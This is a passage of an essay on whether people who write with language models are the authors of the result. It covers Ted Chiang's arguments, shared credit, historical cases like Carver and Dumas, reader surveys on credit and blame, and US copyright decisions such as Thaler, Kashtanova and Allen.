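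Boucher also reports that when his writing goes well he is hardly aware of choosing. Chiang had allowed for unconscious choices, but that raises the question of why they count as choices. The classical account described in *Between Puppet and Actor* (2025) offers a possible answer, which is that an author must be *able* to make conscious choices about what a work expresses. A fluent writer types "coat" without thinking, but she can stop, consider "jacket" and say why it's wrong.

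Chiang returned to the subject with Erickson in June 2025, without naming any of these critics. He imagined a kiosk where a customer types in the plot of a book. Behind it, a librarian finds the closest match in a vast library, changes the proper nouns and hands over the text. Chiang calls the customer a plagiarist, even if every book in the library is out of copyright. He concedes that language models may not stay so close to their originals but doesn't think this changes the ethics. The kiosk shows that requesting a book isn't writing one. The charge of plagiarism is harder to apply to language models, because plagiarism means passing off someone else's work as your own, and most generated chapters don't copy any one book.

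### Writing as a way of finding out what one thinks

Chiang had also argued, in an earlier New Yorker essay that Damiani quotes with approval, that people sometimes discover their ideas only by writing them down. He called a first draft "an original idea expressed poorly" and said the writer's dissatisfaction with it guides the rewriting. A writer who starts from a model's smooth draft may never feel that dissatisfaction.

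Suppose an essayist wants to argue that her town should keep its library open. Three paragraphs into her draft, she realizes she would miss the library as the one warm room in town where nobody has to buy anything. If she had asked a model for eight hundred words on libraries, she would probably have received a sensible essay about literacy and community, and might have agreed with all of it.

Chiang compares writing essays as a student to strength training, and using ChatGPT to write them to taking a forklift into the weight room. The fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson, quoted in Newport's *Brandon Sanderson vs. AI Art*, says he wrote his first manuscript for the satisfaction of finishing a novel and to learn how to write one. He thinks that having a model write the book treats art only as a product.

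Much of this argument concerns what the writer loses, not whether she is the author. A novelist who learns nothing from writing her fortieth book is still its author. Writers also do some of their thinking outside the draft, as Marche's long skate shows. Boucher even credits AI with teaching him to organize an argument, which he says he hadn't learned in decades of writing, though this is only his own account. The argument affects authorship when the writer would have done her thinking in the draft and doesn't do it elsewhere. In that case the ideas aren't hers either, which matters a great deal in an essay.

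### Writing as something one person says to another

*AI can't make art only you can*, a reply to Chiang, argues that his real insight is that a person's choices give a work meaning, regardless of how many choices there are. Chiang himself ends his New Yorker essay by describing art as communication between its maker and an audience.

In his Pluralistic blog post *Why I don't like AI art*, Doctorow (2025) argues that a novelist with a feeling too large to state makes tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny decisions, most of them unconscious, to produce that feeling in a reader. In his view, someone who types a one-line prompt has communicated one line, which the model then dilutes across ten thousand words, just as it would pad three bullet points into a letter of reference.

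If a professor signs such a letter unread, Doctorow is right, and the recipient has learned only three things about the student. But if she reads it closely, deletes a compliment she doesn't believe and would defend the rest in a phone call, she has told the recipient everything in the letter. She can communicate more than she typed in the prompt because what she communicates also depends on what she does with the text.

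*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) reports that the legal scholars Carys Craig and Ian Kerr call the idea of an "AI author" a category mistake, because authorship is a relational and communicative human act. If they are right, the model isn't an author, but the person who prompted it isn't necessarily one either.

### Dictation, ghostwriting and the adopted sentence

John Milton was blind when he composed *Paradise Lost*, so he dictated it to other people. He chose the words, worked out the thought and meant what he said, so he is the author by every argument in this section. A writer can therefore hand over the transcription and still be the author. But if the person taking dictation starts turning rough notes into paragraphs, that person has become a ghostwriter.

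The arguments about choice and communication lead to different conclusions about ghostwriting. The footballer's ghostwriter chose the sentences, but the footballer is the one telling readers about his life. Meaning a text is evidently not enough to make someone its creative author. A person who signs a shop-bought condolence card didn't write the verse inside, even if she means every word. The communication argument is better for identifying who is speaking to the reader, and who should answer for what the text says, than for identifying who made it. When a model writes the sentences, no other person can claim the credit, and a defender of the tool view may say that this makes the person who communicates the author. Chiang would presumably reply that the absence of another human writer doesn't turn a customer into an author.

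The hardest case for this argument is a sentence the writer didn't compose but recognizes as true. Suppose an essayist has spent an hour failing to explain why she stopped visiting her father. Among several bad suggestions, the model produces "I was tired of being forgiven", and she sees at once that this is the reason. By choosing it, she has contributed only a few bits of information. But she means the sentence completely, and she has learned something about herself, even if she learned it by reading.

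In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) asks whether a person's reasons shape the work as it develops, rather than counting steps. Those reasons may form or change during the exchange with the model, but they must survive reflection and affect what happens next, and the person must remain able to refuse the model's direction. The essayist passes this test if she can say why the sentence is right and lets it change the rest of the piece, but not if she keeps it because it sounds good. Cao doesn't think passing is enough to establish full authorship.

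Chiang told Erickson that writers can feel they have done good work only if they have thought about every sentence, so that each is the product of a decision. This is less demanding than choosing every word, and the essayist meets the standard. One sentence worded elsewhere, like a quotation, still leaves her the author of her essay. If she adopts all eight hundred words in the same careful way, she has decided on every sentence but composed none of them. She would still meet Chiang's standard for good work, but not the one in his argument about choosing words.

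### Which of the five uses the arguments reach

These arguments don't apply to proofreading, and they barely apply to getting feedback or ideas from a model. Chiang accepts AI for brainstorming and compares it to the I Ching, the Chinese book of divination that Philip K. Dick consulted to plot *The Man in the High Castle*. Dick still had to write the novel, and the I Ching didn't help him write it any faster. But the argument about thinking does apply to an essayist who gets her whole case from a model and only words it herself.

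When a model rewrites a passage, the author has already done the thinking and chosen the words once. Chiang's argument applies to the wording the model changes, which may be a few phrases or nearly all of it. The author also needs to check that the new version still says what she meant.

A writer who has a model draft from her detailed outline has already made many of the high-level decisions, so the objection about importance supports her claim to authorship more than anyone else's, but the sentences are not hers until she rewrites them.

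All three arguments apply to a writer who supplies a short premise and edits lightly. She has chosen few of the words and done little of the thinking, and if she only skimmed the result, she hasn't adopted it as her own. The idea is hers, but Chiang told Erickson that having an idea for a book doesn't make someone its author any more than having an idea for a flying car makes someone its inventor.

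## The case that authorship depends on how the work is divided

A novelist who gives a model forty pages of outline contributes much more to the book than one who gives it only a premise. Asking only whether each is "the author" hides that difference. Some philosophers prefer to ask who supplied which part of a text. They hold that authorship comes in degrees or that several contributors can share it, so a person might be the author of a book's plot but only the editor of its prose.

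### One scene made five ways

Suppose a novelist needs a short scene in which a woman called Nora sells her late father's boat. The buyer lifts a seat and finds the name Daniel painted underneath. Nora has never heard of a Daniel, but she says it was the boat's old name and takes the money.

If the novelist uses a model only to proofread, she writes all of this and the model changes "layed" to "laid". If she wants feedback, she shows it a draft in which Nora bursts into tears. The model suggests that Nora might lie instead, and the novelist writes the lie herself.

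The novelist asks the model to rewrite "Nora looked at the name for a long time and felt that she had not really known her father." The model returns "Nora read the name twice. Her father had painted it with care." This is shorter, but it adds a fact she never decided on, that Nora's father took trouble over the lettering.

She can give the model an outline of the scene that lists the haggling, the seat, the name, the lie and the money. The model writes six hundred words, and she rewrites about a third of them. Or she can give it a premise, "a woman sells her late father's boat and learns a secret about him". The model invents the buyer, the name and the lie, and she cuts one paragraph.

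| Use | Premise | Structure | Sentences | Selection | Final approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Writer | Writer | Writer | Writer | Writer |
| Feedback and ideas | Writer | Writer, except the lie | Writer | Writer | Writer |
| Rewriting her passage | Writer | Writer | Both | Writer | Writer |
| Drafting from her outline | Writer | Writer | Model for two thirds | Writer | Writer |
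| Drafting from a premise | Writer | Model | Model | Writer, who cut one paragraph | Writer |

Someone who sees the model as a tool would call the novelist the author in all five cases, though Marche's caution about his own book suggests that some would not say she *wrote* the last two. Chiang's argument implies that the line falls somewhere within rewriting, at the point where the model's wording outweighs hers.

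People who judge authorship by how the work is divided can assess each contribution separately, without drawing a single line between authors and non-authors. They can say that she is the author of the first three versions, with an acknowledgment to the model for the lie. In the version from her outline, she is the author of the story and a third of the prose. In the last version, she contributed an idea and some light editing. The US Copyright Office also considers the human and AI contributions to a mixed work separately when it registers the work.

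### Criteria for sharing out the credit

Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2024), in *Engaging the many-hands problem of generative-AI outputs*, set out a detailed version of this view. They argue that it is misleading to ask for *the* creator of something made with generative AI, because the user, the program, its developers and the people whose work trained it may all have contributed. They propose to weigh each contribution by several features:

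- Relevance and non-redundancy: how different the result would be without the contribution, and how easily something else could have replaced it. Without the suggested lie, Nora's scene ends differently.
- Control: how precisely and reliably a contributor can steer the result. A novelist who happens to like the first draft still has control if she would have managed to change a draft she disliked.
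- Originality: how new the contribution is. A daughter learning a secret about her father is a common premise, and the name under the seat is less so.
- Time and effort: each contributor's share of the labor, which for a program means computation.
- Leadership: steering the work toward a result one has in mind. A program scores nothing here, because it has no intentions.
- Independence: how far a contributor works without detailed guidance.
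- Directness: whether the contribution shapes this particular work or only makes it possible. A friend who lends a painter a studio is indispensable but doesn't affect what is in the picture. The less direct a contribution is, the less its other features count.

All of these come in degrees, and no single one is enough to make someone a creator. Khosrowi and colleagues apply them to two imaginary users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Jake types "cat on a mat" and takes the first of four pictures. Jill, a professional artist, starts from her own sketch and works through many versions until she gets the image she had in mind. Jill has a stronger claim to be the creator than the program does, while Jake's claim is weaker than the program's.

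Their literary example is a novelist called Jayani, who asks ChatGPT for an original plan, follows it exactly and writes every sentence herself. They think ChatGPT has some claim to be a co-creator of her novel, because it controlled the direction of the story, though it had almost no control over any given page. Jayani's style, effort and added ideas make her a co-creator too. If Jayani instead writes the plan and ChatGPT writes the book, they suggest, people may come to see ChatGPT as a mere tool for carrying out her vision.

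That reversal is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If Jayani gets a share of the credit for the novel by writing the sentences, ChatGPT should too. Khosrowi and colleagues themselves argue that it begs the question to credit a friend who sketches a cat on request but not a program that does much the same. Since they don't say how much each feature counts, their framework can't settle a disagreement between someone who values plans and someone who values sentences. It can show them exactly what they disagree about, which is most of what its inventors hope it will do.

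They also limit their claim to what comes straight out of the program. They leave aside later editing, on which many writers would base their claim to authorship. They use "creator" to mean something less than "author". A student who works ChatGPT's paragraphs into an essay on climate change may be a co-creator of the text, they say, but he isn't the essay's author unless he controls its argument.

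Philosophers of joint authorship usually require more than a contribution. In *We Did It*, Tollefsen and Bacharach (2010) distinguish coauthors from mere contributors by their joint commitment to make the work together. A model can't commit itself to anything, so by this test the novelist has no coauthor, and the parts of Nora's scene that she neither wrote nor shaped may have no author. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that some philosophers call the output of such programs authorless, while others propose a form of coauthorship based on the norms for academic papers.

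If authorship comes in degrees, measuring them would help, but the measurements so far are easily distorted. The previous section described a score that compares how surprising a text is to a model with and without the person's input. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) shows that meaningless ID codes can inflate a score of this kind. When the input included some codes that also appeared in the finished document, the human share rose by 32 to 51 points on average, although the document hadn't changed. In one set of 30 documents, adding eight such codes raised the share more than giving the model a summary instead of a title did.

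*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) uses a different method, tracing who shaped the goals of a piece of work as a conversation goes on. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) summarizes the findings as suggesting that AI has limited influence on the overall direction and more on small decisions, which users don't always notice. The father's careful lettering is one such decision, and a novelist who overlooked it would sincerely report that the model had only tightened her sentence.

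### How people have divided books and films

Writers shared drafting and editing with other people long before language models existed. Gordon Lish, Raymond Carver's editor at Knopf, cut the manuscript of *What We Talk About When We Talk About Love* (1981) by more than half and changed titles and endings. In Carver's "A Small, Good Thing", a boy dies after a car hits him, and his parents later eat warm rolls with the baker who had been pestering them about an uncollected birthday cake. Lish's version, "The Bath", ends with a phone call while the boy is still in hospital. Carver begged Lish to stop publication, but then let the book appear.

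People call Carver the author because he invented the characters and events and wrote most of the sentences that survived. But critics praised the book for its bareness, and much of that came from Lish. An editor can apparently contribute far more by choosing what to keep than the number of words he wrote would suggest.

Auguste Maquet worked out the plots of *The Three Musketeers* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* with Alexandre Dumas and wrote drafts, which Dumas rewrote and expanded. Only Dumas signed the books. He had given them their final wording, and his name sold newspapers. Maquet sued, and in 1858 a Paris court awarded him money but not a place on the title page. A novelist who thoroughly rewrites a model's draft can cite Dumas as a precedent, though few people now think Maquet was treated fairly.

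When a book is ghostwritten, the contract determines whose name goes on it. Khosrowi and colleagues mention the actor Millie Bobby Brown's novel, *Nineteen Steps* (2023), which Kathleen McGurl wrote from Brown's family history. Brown's name is on the cover because readers were buying a book by Brown. Such a credit is good evidence of how publishers use the word "author", but not of who made the text.

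Digital Watch's *Will AI turn novel-writing into a collaborative process* cites the thriller writer James Patterson as a precedent for producing fiction in volume. Patterson typically gives a co-writer a long outline and comments on the drafts. Both names go on the cover, his in much larger type. This resembles having a model draft from an outline, except that the co-writer gets a credit and a share of the money.

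Film theorists long treated the director as a film's single author because they thought one person's vision unifies the work of the writer, actors and camera crew. Tollefsen and Bacharach report that philosophers including Berys Gaut and Paisley Livingston have since argued that many films have several authors. Khosrowi and colleagues add that famous directors tend to get the credit for gaps that other people filled. A director who asks for a tenth take is doing something like what a writer does when regenerating a paragraph, but the film's credits still name the actor who spoke the line.

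### Why final approval is too weak a test

The novelist approves Nora's scene in all five versions, so her approval can't be what makes her more of an author in some than in others. Approval can't be enough for authorship either, because a painter is still the one who made a commissioned portrait, even though the client can reject it, ask for changes and decide whether anyone sees it.

Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, give the example of a manager who is responsible for sending an email that a secretary composed. They conclude that authority over a text's release makes a person answerable for it, but that creative credit needs other grounds. Those grounds depend on the role the person claims. Choosing an AI-generated illustration for publication may support a designer's claim to have selected it, but not a claim to be its sole creator.

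Cao explains why even a lot of choosing may not make someone an author. A writer can click "regenerate" for an hour and still only be picking among things the program tends to produce, while its output gradually shapes what she likes. Cao suggests that writers ask themselves what fluent text they would reject and why, whether the program changed their mind about anything, and whether they can come up with a direction it didn't offer.

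Suppose the model's first draft has Nora confess to the buyer that she has never heard of Daniel. The novelist rejects it because Nora is too proud to confess, asks for a version in which she lies, and then revises an earlier chapter to show that pride. The novelist has exercised the final say, as a client might, but her reason for rejecting the draft has also changed the rest of the book. A very demanding client could do the same with a painter, and it seems fair to say that such a client has started to collaborate.

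### Coral Hart, Rie Kudan and Vauhini Vara

Coral Hart produced books so quickly that it was hard to tell how much she contributed to them. In The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), she says she plans each book's concept, style, character details and chapter outlines before her system generates a draft. She says a chatbot that is simply told to write a book returns "a flaming dumpster fire of trash". She runs the draft through AI for structural edits, then again to catch dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes have changed color. A human proofreader removes any remaining signs of AI and does some rewriting.

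If that is accurate, Hart supplies the premise and the structure, as the novelist did when she outlined Nora's scene. Unlike the novelist, Hart leaves revision mostly to programs and a proofreader. Wilkins remarks that "author" doesn't feel quite accurate for her. By the criteria of Khosrowi and colleagues, she has leadership and control over the stories but little control over any given page, which makes her more like Patterson than Carver. Her claim to authorship depends on how strong her outlines are, and at about four books a week, she has little time to develop the characters and plot for each one. She does bring experience to the work, having spent 14 years in publishing and written several dozen books without AI.

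Rie Kudan's case is different because, by her account, the generated text in her novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* supplies the replies of a chatbot that the main character, an architect, consults. The novel won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most important literary awards, in January 2024, and Kudan said that about 5% of it was taken word for word from generative AI. Before she explained how she had used that text, many readers thought ChatGPT had written some of her narration. The 5% figure didn't show which parts of the novel were generated. Kudan used the text as a machine's words, much as a novelist might include a real parking notice, so even Chiang's argument gives little reason to doubt that she wrote the novel.

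Vauhini Vara's essay "Ghosts", which The Believer published in 2021, prints her own words in bold, which shows readers how she and GPT-3, an early language model, divided the work. Vara had never managed to write about her sister's death from cancer. She began the story nine times and let the model continue it. The first time, she gave it one sentence, and it wrote a story in which the sister recovers. In later attempts, she supplied more of the truth and left the model less to invent. In one of them, the model made up a memory of the sister holding the narrator's hand in a car.

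Vara later wrote that she thought GPT-3 had produced the best lines in the essay. She didn't write those lines, as the bold type shows. But she arranged the nine attempts so that readers would see false versions give way to a truer one, and the model contributed nothing to that design. She is the author of "Ghosts" much as someone who publishes an annotated correspondence is the author of that book, and her claim is stronger because she prompted every reply. Colella finds in *The language of the digital air* that literary books made with AI tend to come with unusually long explanatory material, which gives clues to how the person and the program worked together; Vara put her explanation in the essay itself.

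### How much credit people give a model

Philosophers' intuitions about Jake and Jayani may not be typical. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 people at a large technology company about documents written at work. Half imagined writing with an AI system and half with a human colleague. Participants rated who deserved authorship for each kind of help, and the researchers converted the ratings to numbers from −3 (the participant is the sole author) through 0 (equal authors) to +3 (the partner is the sole author). Several of these kinds of help resemble the five uses fairly closely.

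| Use | Nearest task in the survey | AI partner's average | Human partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 (no credit) | −2.15 (acknowledgment) |
| Feedback and ideas | Gives ideas or feedback on request | −1.64 (acknowledgment) | −1.54 (acknowledgment) |
| Rewriting | Improves readability and clarity | −2.04 (acknowledgment) | −1.63 (acknowledgment) |
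| Drafting from an outline | Turns your notes and ideas into cohesive writing | −0.04 (equal author) | 0.17 (equal author) |
| Drafting from a premise | Writes the full text | 2.05 (primary author) | 2.70 (sole author) |

People gave the AI less credit than a colleague for almost every kind of help, though the gaps for feedback and for writing up notes could be due to chance. They still considered an AI an equal author when it turned their notes into prose, which is far more credit than the "mere tool" that Khosrowi and colleagues imagined in Jayani's case would get. They also gave more credit for adding ideas than for improving style. These were office documents, and people may judge a novel differently, since style matters more there.

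In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2024) asked 602 participants to judge a writer who had received a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how far participants regarded the writer as the author, but whether it came from a person or an AI didn't. They gave AI helpers less credit than human helpers who had done the same amount, even though the writer lost as much credit either way. Some of the credit therefore went to nobody, which is roughly what philosophers who speak of authorless works would expect.

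Even light help from AI can reduce the credit readers give a writer. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), readers who knew that writers had used AI for editing gave them less credit for their articles than readers who knew the writers had worked without it.

The wording of the question can also affect who gets credit. MIT Sloan describes a study of AI art in which people gave an AI more credit the more human-like it seemed to them, and calling it a tool shifted credit toward the humans involved. Calling a language model a "tool" can therefore lead people to credit the writer before anyone has argued that the description is accurate.

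### Less credit for good text, full blame for bad

A writer who uses a model may be in a worse position than these experiments suggest, because losing credit for a text doesn't reduce her responsibility for it. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that a person has to put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice to deserve credit for a good result, while carelessness is enough to deserve blame for a bad one.

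Suppose a memoirist skims a generated chapter and publishes it. The chapter contains a lovely description of her grandmother's kitchen and a false claim that a neighbor stole from the till. She can't take much credit for the description, since she only let it through. But she is to blame for publishing the false claim, even though the model wrote it, because checking the chapter was her job.

It follows that a client who commissions a text and approves the final version can fairly be blamed for it, but has only a weak claim to credit on the basis of that approval. The argument also covers fewer cases than its name suggests, since a memoirist who plans the chapter and reworks every paragraph has shown effort and talent and can claim credit in the ordinary way.

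In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and puts it online, where it does either a lot of good or a lot of harm. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. Using an ordinary language model lowered Robin's credit by about 25 points in the United States, 19 in the United Kingdom and 12 in China, compared with writing the post unaided. A programming error spoiled that comparison in Singapore. Blame stayed about the same in the United States and China and rose by 11 points in the United Kingdom.

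In another version, Robin used a model that had received further training on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants then gave Robin more credit, and the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish it from the credit given for unaided work. Robin had put no more effort into this post than into the other generated one, so participants were apparently counting the effort behind the earlier writing. They were rating credit for a post's good effects, which is not the same as authorship. But if readers judge fiction the same way, a novelist who trains a model on her own thirty books could keep much of the credit for a thirty-first that she had only skimmed.

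## Whether the writer controls the wording: the test in copyright law

If a stranger starts selling copies of a chapter that a novelist wrote with a language model, a court has to decide whether she can stop him. In the United States, that depends largely on who controlled the wording. She holds the copyright in the sentences she wrote or substantially reworked, and usually in the way she put the book together, but not in what the model wrote from her instructions, however long she spent on them.

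### Why copyright depends on expression

Copyright covers a work's expression, meaning its particular wording and arrangement, but not its ideas. If a novelist writes a scene in which a woman sells her late father's boat and finds a stranger's name under the seat, anyone else may write a scene with the same premise as long as they don't copy the novelist's wording or arrangement. If copyright also covered the idea, they would need the novelist's permission.

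Expression includes more than the literal words. Someone who retold a whole novel in new sentences, keeping every scene and reversal in order, could still infringe its copyright, because American courts treat a sufficiently detailed sequence of events as expression. They have never set how detailed a plot must be to qualify. A premise is clearly an idea, but a forty-page outline may count as expression.

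The US Supreme Court described an author as the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a dispute over a sculpture that an advocacy group had conceived and an artist had made. Two years later, in *Feist v. Rural*, a case about a telephone directory, the Court held that copyright requires very little creativity but that hard work alone does not earn it. A month spent writing prompts therefore does not in itself strengthen a writer's claim to copyright.

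### How the Copyright Office sorts the uses of AI

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies these rules to text, pictures and music made with AI. A writer has copyright in her own words as soon as she writes them down, but she generally has to apply to register an American work with the Office before she can sue over it. Judges don't have to follow the report, but it guides the officials who decide what she can register.

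Using AI doesn't affect a writer's copyright if the expression remains hers. The Office accepts AI that enhances a person's expression, such as software that removes a crowd from a film shot. It also accepts brainstorming, so a novelist who asks a model for a preliminary outline, consults it and writes her own book has the same copyright as if she had never asked. The Office considers how she uses the program rather than the type of program, so it can treat using a chatbot to copyedit her prose differently from using the same chatbot to write it.

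Copyright can protect a prompt that is creative enough, but the Copyright Office holds that this protection gives the writer no rights in the model's output.

A writer keeps her rights in any of her own work that people can still perceive in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses growing around it, gave the drawing to an image generator with a short prompt, and got back a realistic, three-dimensional version. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the parts of Kashtanova's drawing that remained visible, including the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems, but not the realistic lips or the lighting. The Office's report mentions a similar use for prose, in which a writer uploads a first-person story and has a program convert it to the third person. Most of her sentences would still be recognizable, but a complete rewrite might leave only her sequence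 of events.

An outline is harder to classify. The Copyright Office distinguishes a writer's own work, which she enters into a program and which is still visible in the output, from a prompt that only describes the result she wants. A forty-page outline can be both. Any dialogue from it that reappears in the finished chapter is hers. If the chapter also follows her detailed chain of events, she can argue that readers perceive her expression there too, but the Office gives no example of that kind.

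Finally, a writer can gain copyright through what she does with generated text. If she selects and arranges passages creatively, she owns the arrangement but not the passages. The Office generally won't register a compilation of only two or three items. Sorrentino's "Almost Infinite" would probably qualify, since he chose and ordered the eight versions it contains. He also revised them, and a writer who changes generated text enough owns her changes.

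The Office looks more favorably on tools that let a user select one region of a picture and regenerate it, because they can give the user control over individual elements. It mentions a similar feature of ChatGPT that lets a writer highlight part of a document and ask for changes there. The writer is still prompting, only in smaller pieces, so the line between a prompt and a modification is less firm than it first appears. The distinction still makes some sense, because someone who chooses among versions of every sentence determines far more of a novel than someone who chooses among whole drafts, as the earlier calculation in bits suggested.

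### Why the Office says prompts are not enough

The Office's main argument is that a prompt conveys ideas and the program determines how those ideas are expressed. As an example, officials gave Google's Gemini a long prompt for a professional photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture included the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the highly detailed wood described in the prompt. Gemini also filled in everything the prompt had left open, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the officials ran the same prompt again, the new picture showed a very different cat.

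A model that followed instructions more closely would include the wood and leave out the hand, which would weaken part of this demonstration. But it would still have to pick a breed, because the prompt didn't specify one. In fiction, likewise, a model that follows every line of a two-page chapter plan still has to choose several thousand words that the plan doesn't contain. The Office accepts that prompts may one day give users enough control to make them authors. It also points out that some programs now rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, which reduces the user's control.

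It supports the argument with cases about commissioned work. A client who gives an artist detailed directions, but has no influence over how the artist carries them out, isn't an author. A client whose helper only transcribes is. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man told a printer in specific detail how to rescale and combine a set of maps, and the court held that he was the author because the printer hadn't changed the substance of his expression. Milton, who dictated *Paradise Lost*, would easily pass that test, but a writer who asks a model for a chapter would not, because the model has to compose it.

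The U.S. Copyright Office argues that someone who hires an artist can at least oversee and understand what the artist contributes, whereas a prompter uses a program that even experts can't fully explain. Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* objects that the Office doesn't clearly explain why an AI user can't also count as overseeing the work, if she can show enough influence over the final result. The objection is fair, because a novelist can read a model's draft as closely as a human ghostwriter's without knowing how either produced it. But this helps her claim to authorship less than it seems to, because a client who supervises a ghostwriter closely usually isn't the author of the ghostwriter's sentences.

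The Copyright Office reasoned that revising a prompt repeatedly gives a writer more outputs to choose from, but no more control over how the program makes them. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association had told the Office that someone who keeps revising a prompt until the result is right is like a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The Office sided instead with the Authors Guild, which compared that person to someone spinning a roulette wheel.

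That is fair to someone who only clicks "regenerate", but less so to the novelist who rejected Nora's confession and asked for a lie instead. The novelist's instruction changed the draft in the way she intended. The Office could reply that she still supplied only the idea that Nora lies, and that the model again supplied the words. That reply works for one instruction, but it is harder to defend after two hundred instructions about what happens in a single scene, because a sufficiently detailed sequence of events can itself be expression.

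The Office also doesn't accept that a user becomes the author by adopting a result she likes. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that such a user is like someone who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds exactly the picture he imagined in a gallery, but didn't paint it. The Office also agreed with another commenter that selecting a single output isn't a creative act. The essayist who recognized "I was tired of being forgiven" as the truth about her father would therefore have no copyright in that sentence, though copyright rarely covers so short a phrase anyway.

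### What the registration decisions and court cases establish

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is the best-known American case on AI authorship, but its ruling is narrow. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture that he said a machine had created autonomously. He listed his program, the Creativity Machine, as the only author, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Act ties the length of copyright to the author's lifetime, for instance, which makes no sense for a program. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Since Thaler hadn't claimed any creative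 part in the picture, the appeals court didn't decide how much human direction would be enough.

The Copyright Office's decisions give more guidance on works that mix human and generated material. In 2022 it registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that Kashtanova wrote, and illustrated with the image generator Midjourney. When officials learned how Kashtanova had made the pictures, they canceled the registration and issued a narrower one in February 2023. It covered the text and the selection and arrangement of words and images, but not the individual images. Kashtanova had also retouched a character's mouth in Photoshop, but the Office considered that change too slight to qualify for copyright. A novelist who makes a few small edits to a generated chapter should expect a similar decision.

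Elisa Shupe, a US Army veteran with disabilities, used ChatGPT extensively to write *AI Machinations*, a novel based partly on her own life. The Copyright Office first refused to register it. In 2024, after Shupe appealed, the Office registered her as the author of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of text generated by AI, though she had wanted protection for the text itself. Nobody may reproduce the whole book without permission, but someone could in principle reuse individual generated sentences in another book.

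Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, obtained a similar registration in January 2025 for an image, "A Single Piece of American Cheese". About 35 times, he had selected part of a generated picture and had the program fill it in again. The Office refused at first but changed its mind when he documented the process. A lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* calls the image entirely AI-generated. So a person can own the arrangement of a picture without owning any element in it, just as Shupe can own the order of sentences she didn't write.

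Jason Allen claims copyright in a picture that includes parts generated by Midjourney. He used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and then refined it in Photoshop. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* describes his prompts as numerous and specific, covering the picture's colors, style and era. Allen didn't disclose his use of AI when he applied for registration, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, but the Copyright Office already knew about the picture from its prize. The Office asked him to exclude the generated parts from his claim and refused registration when he declined. He sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026)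 describes *Allen v. Perlmutter* as still pending on May 28, 2026, after both sides had asked for judgment without a trial. The case may produce the first American court ruling on how much a person's prompts can count toward authorship.

Another pending suit is closer to what writers do when they ask a model to restyle their prose. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI program redo the picture in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result because it found that his photograph, unlike Kashtanova's drawing, wasn't clearly visible in it. Sahni sued in California in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) argues that his case may be stronger than Allen's, because he started from his own work and it isn't clear what he should disclaim. A novelist who has a model retell her chapter in the style of Hemingway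 would face the same uncertainty. Even if Sahni or Allen wins, the court might only order the Office to examine his case more carefully.

### Whether prompters face a stricter rule than photographers

Allen cites *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, the case of the Oscar Wilde portrait, to argue that the Copyright Office treats people who use AI unfairly. He says photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the picture, while the Office demands precise control from people who use AI. According to IP & Media Law Updates, the government replied that Allen had passed ideas to a system that made its own expressive choices, and that he could have registered his Photoshop work if he had disclaimed the rest.

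The U.S. Copyright Office says that a wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running owns the photograph, mainly because she chose the angle, location, speed and exposure. She owns it even though she doesn't know when an animal will step into the frame. Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land either, but he chose the colors, built up the layers and moved his own arm. The Office concludes that the degree of human control matters, not whether the person could predict the result. This conclusion is in tension with the demonstration in which officials ran the cat prompt twice and treated the different results as a sign that the user lacked control.

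Gans makes a different complaint in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*. He writes that his prompt for a newsletter illustration "didn't come from nowhere", because he wanted to catch readers' attention and be funny. But a client who commissions a cartoon has the same aims, and the cartoonist still owns the copyright unless a contract transfers it.

Allen's argument is most persuasive about casual snapshots. A guest who points a phone at a birthday cake and taps once will normally own the picture, though she has made far fewer choices than Allen did with his 624 prompts. It is therefore hard to justify treating them differently by counting choices. A better justification is that the guest's copyright restricts other people very little. She owns only her view of the cake, so another guest can photograph the same cake. If a prompter owned a generated novel, she could stop others from copying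 a hundred thousand words that she hadn't chosen. That is a good reason to limit what a prompter can own, but it doesn't show that 624 prompts contain no expression.

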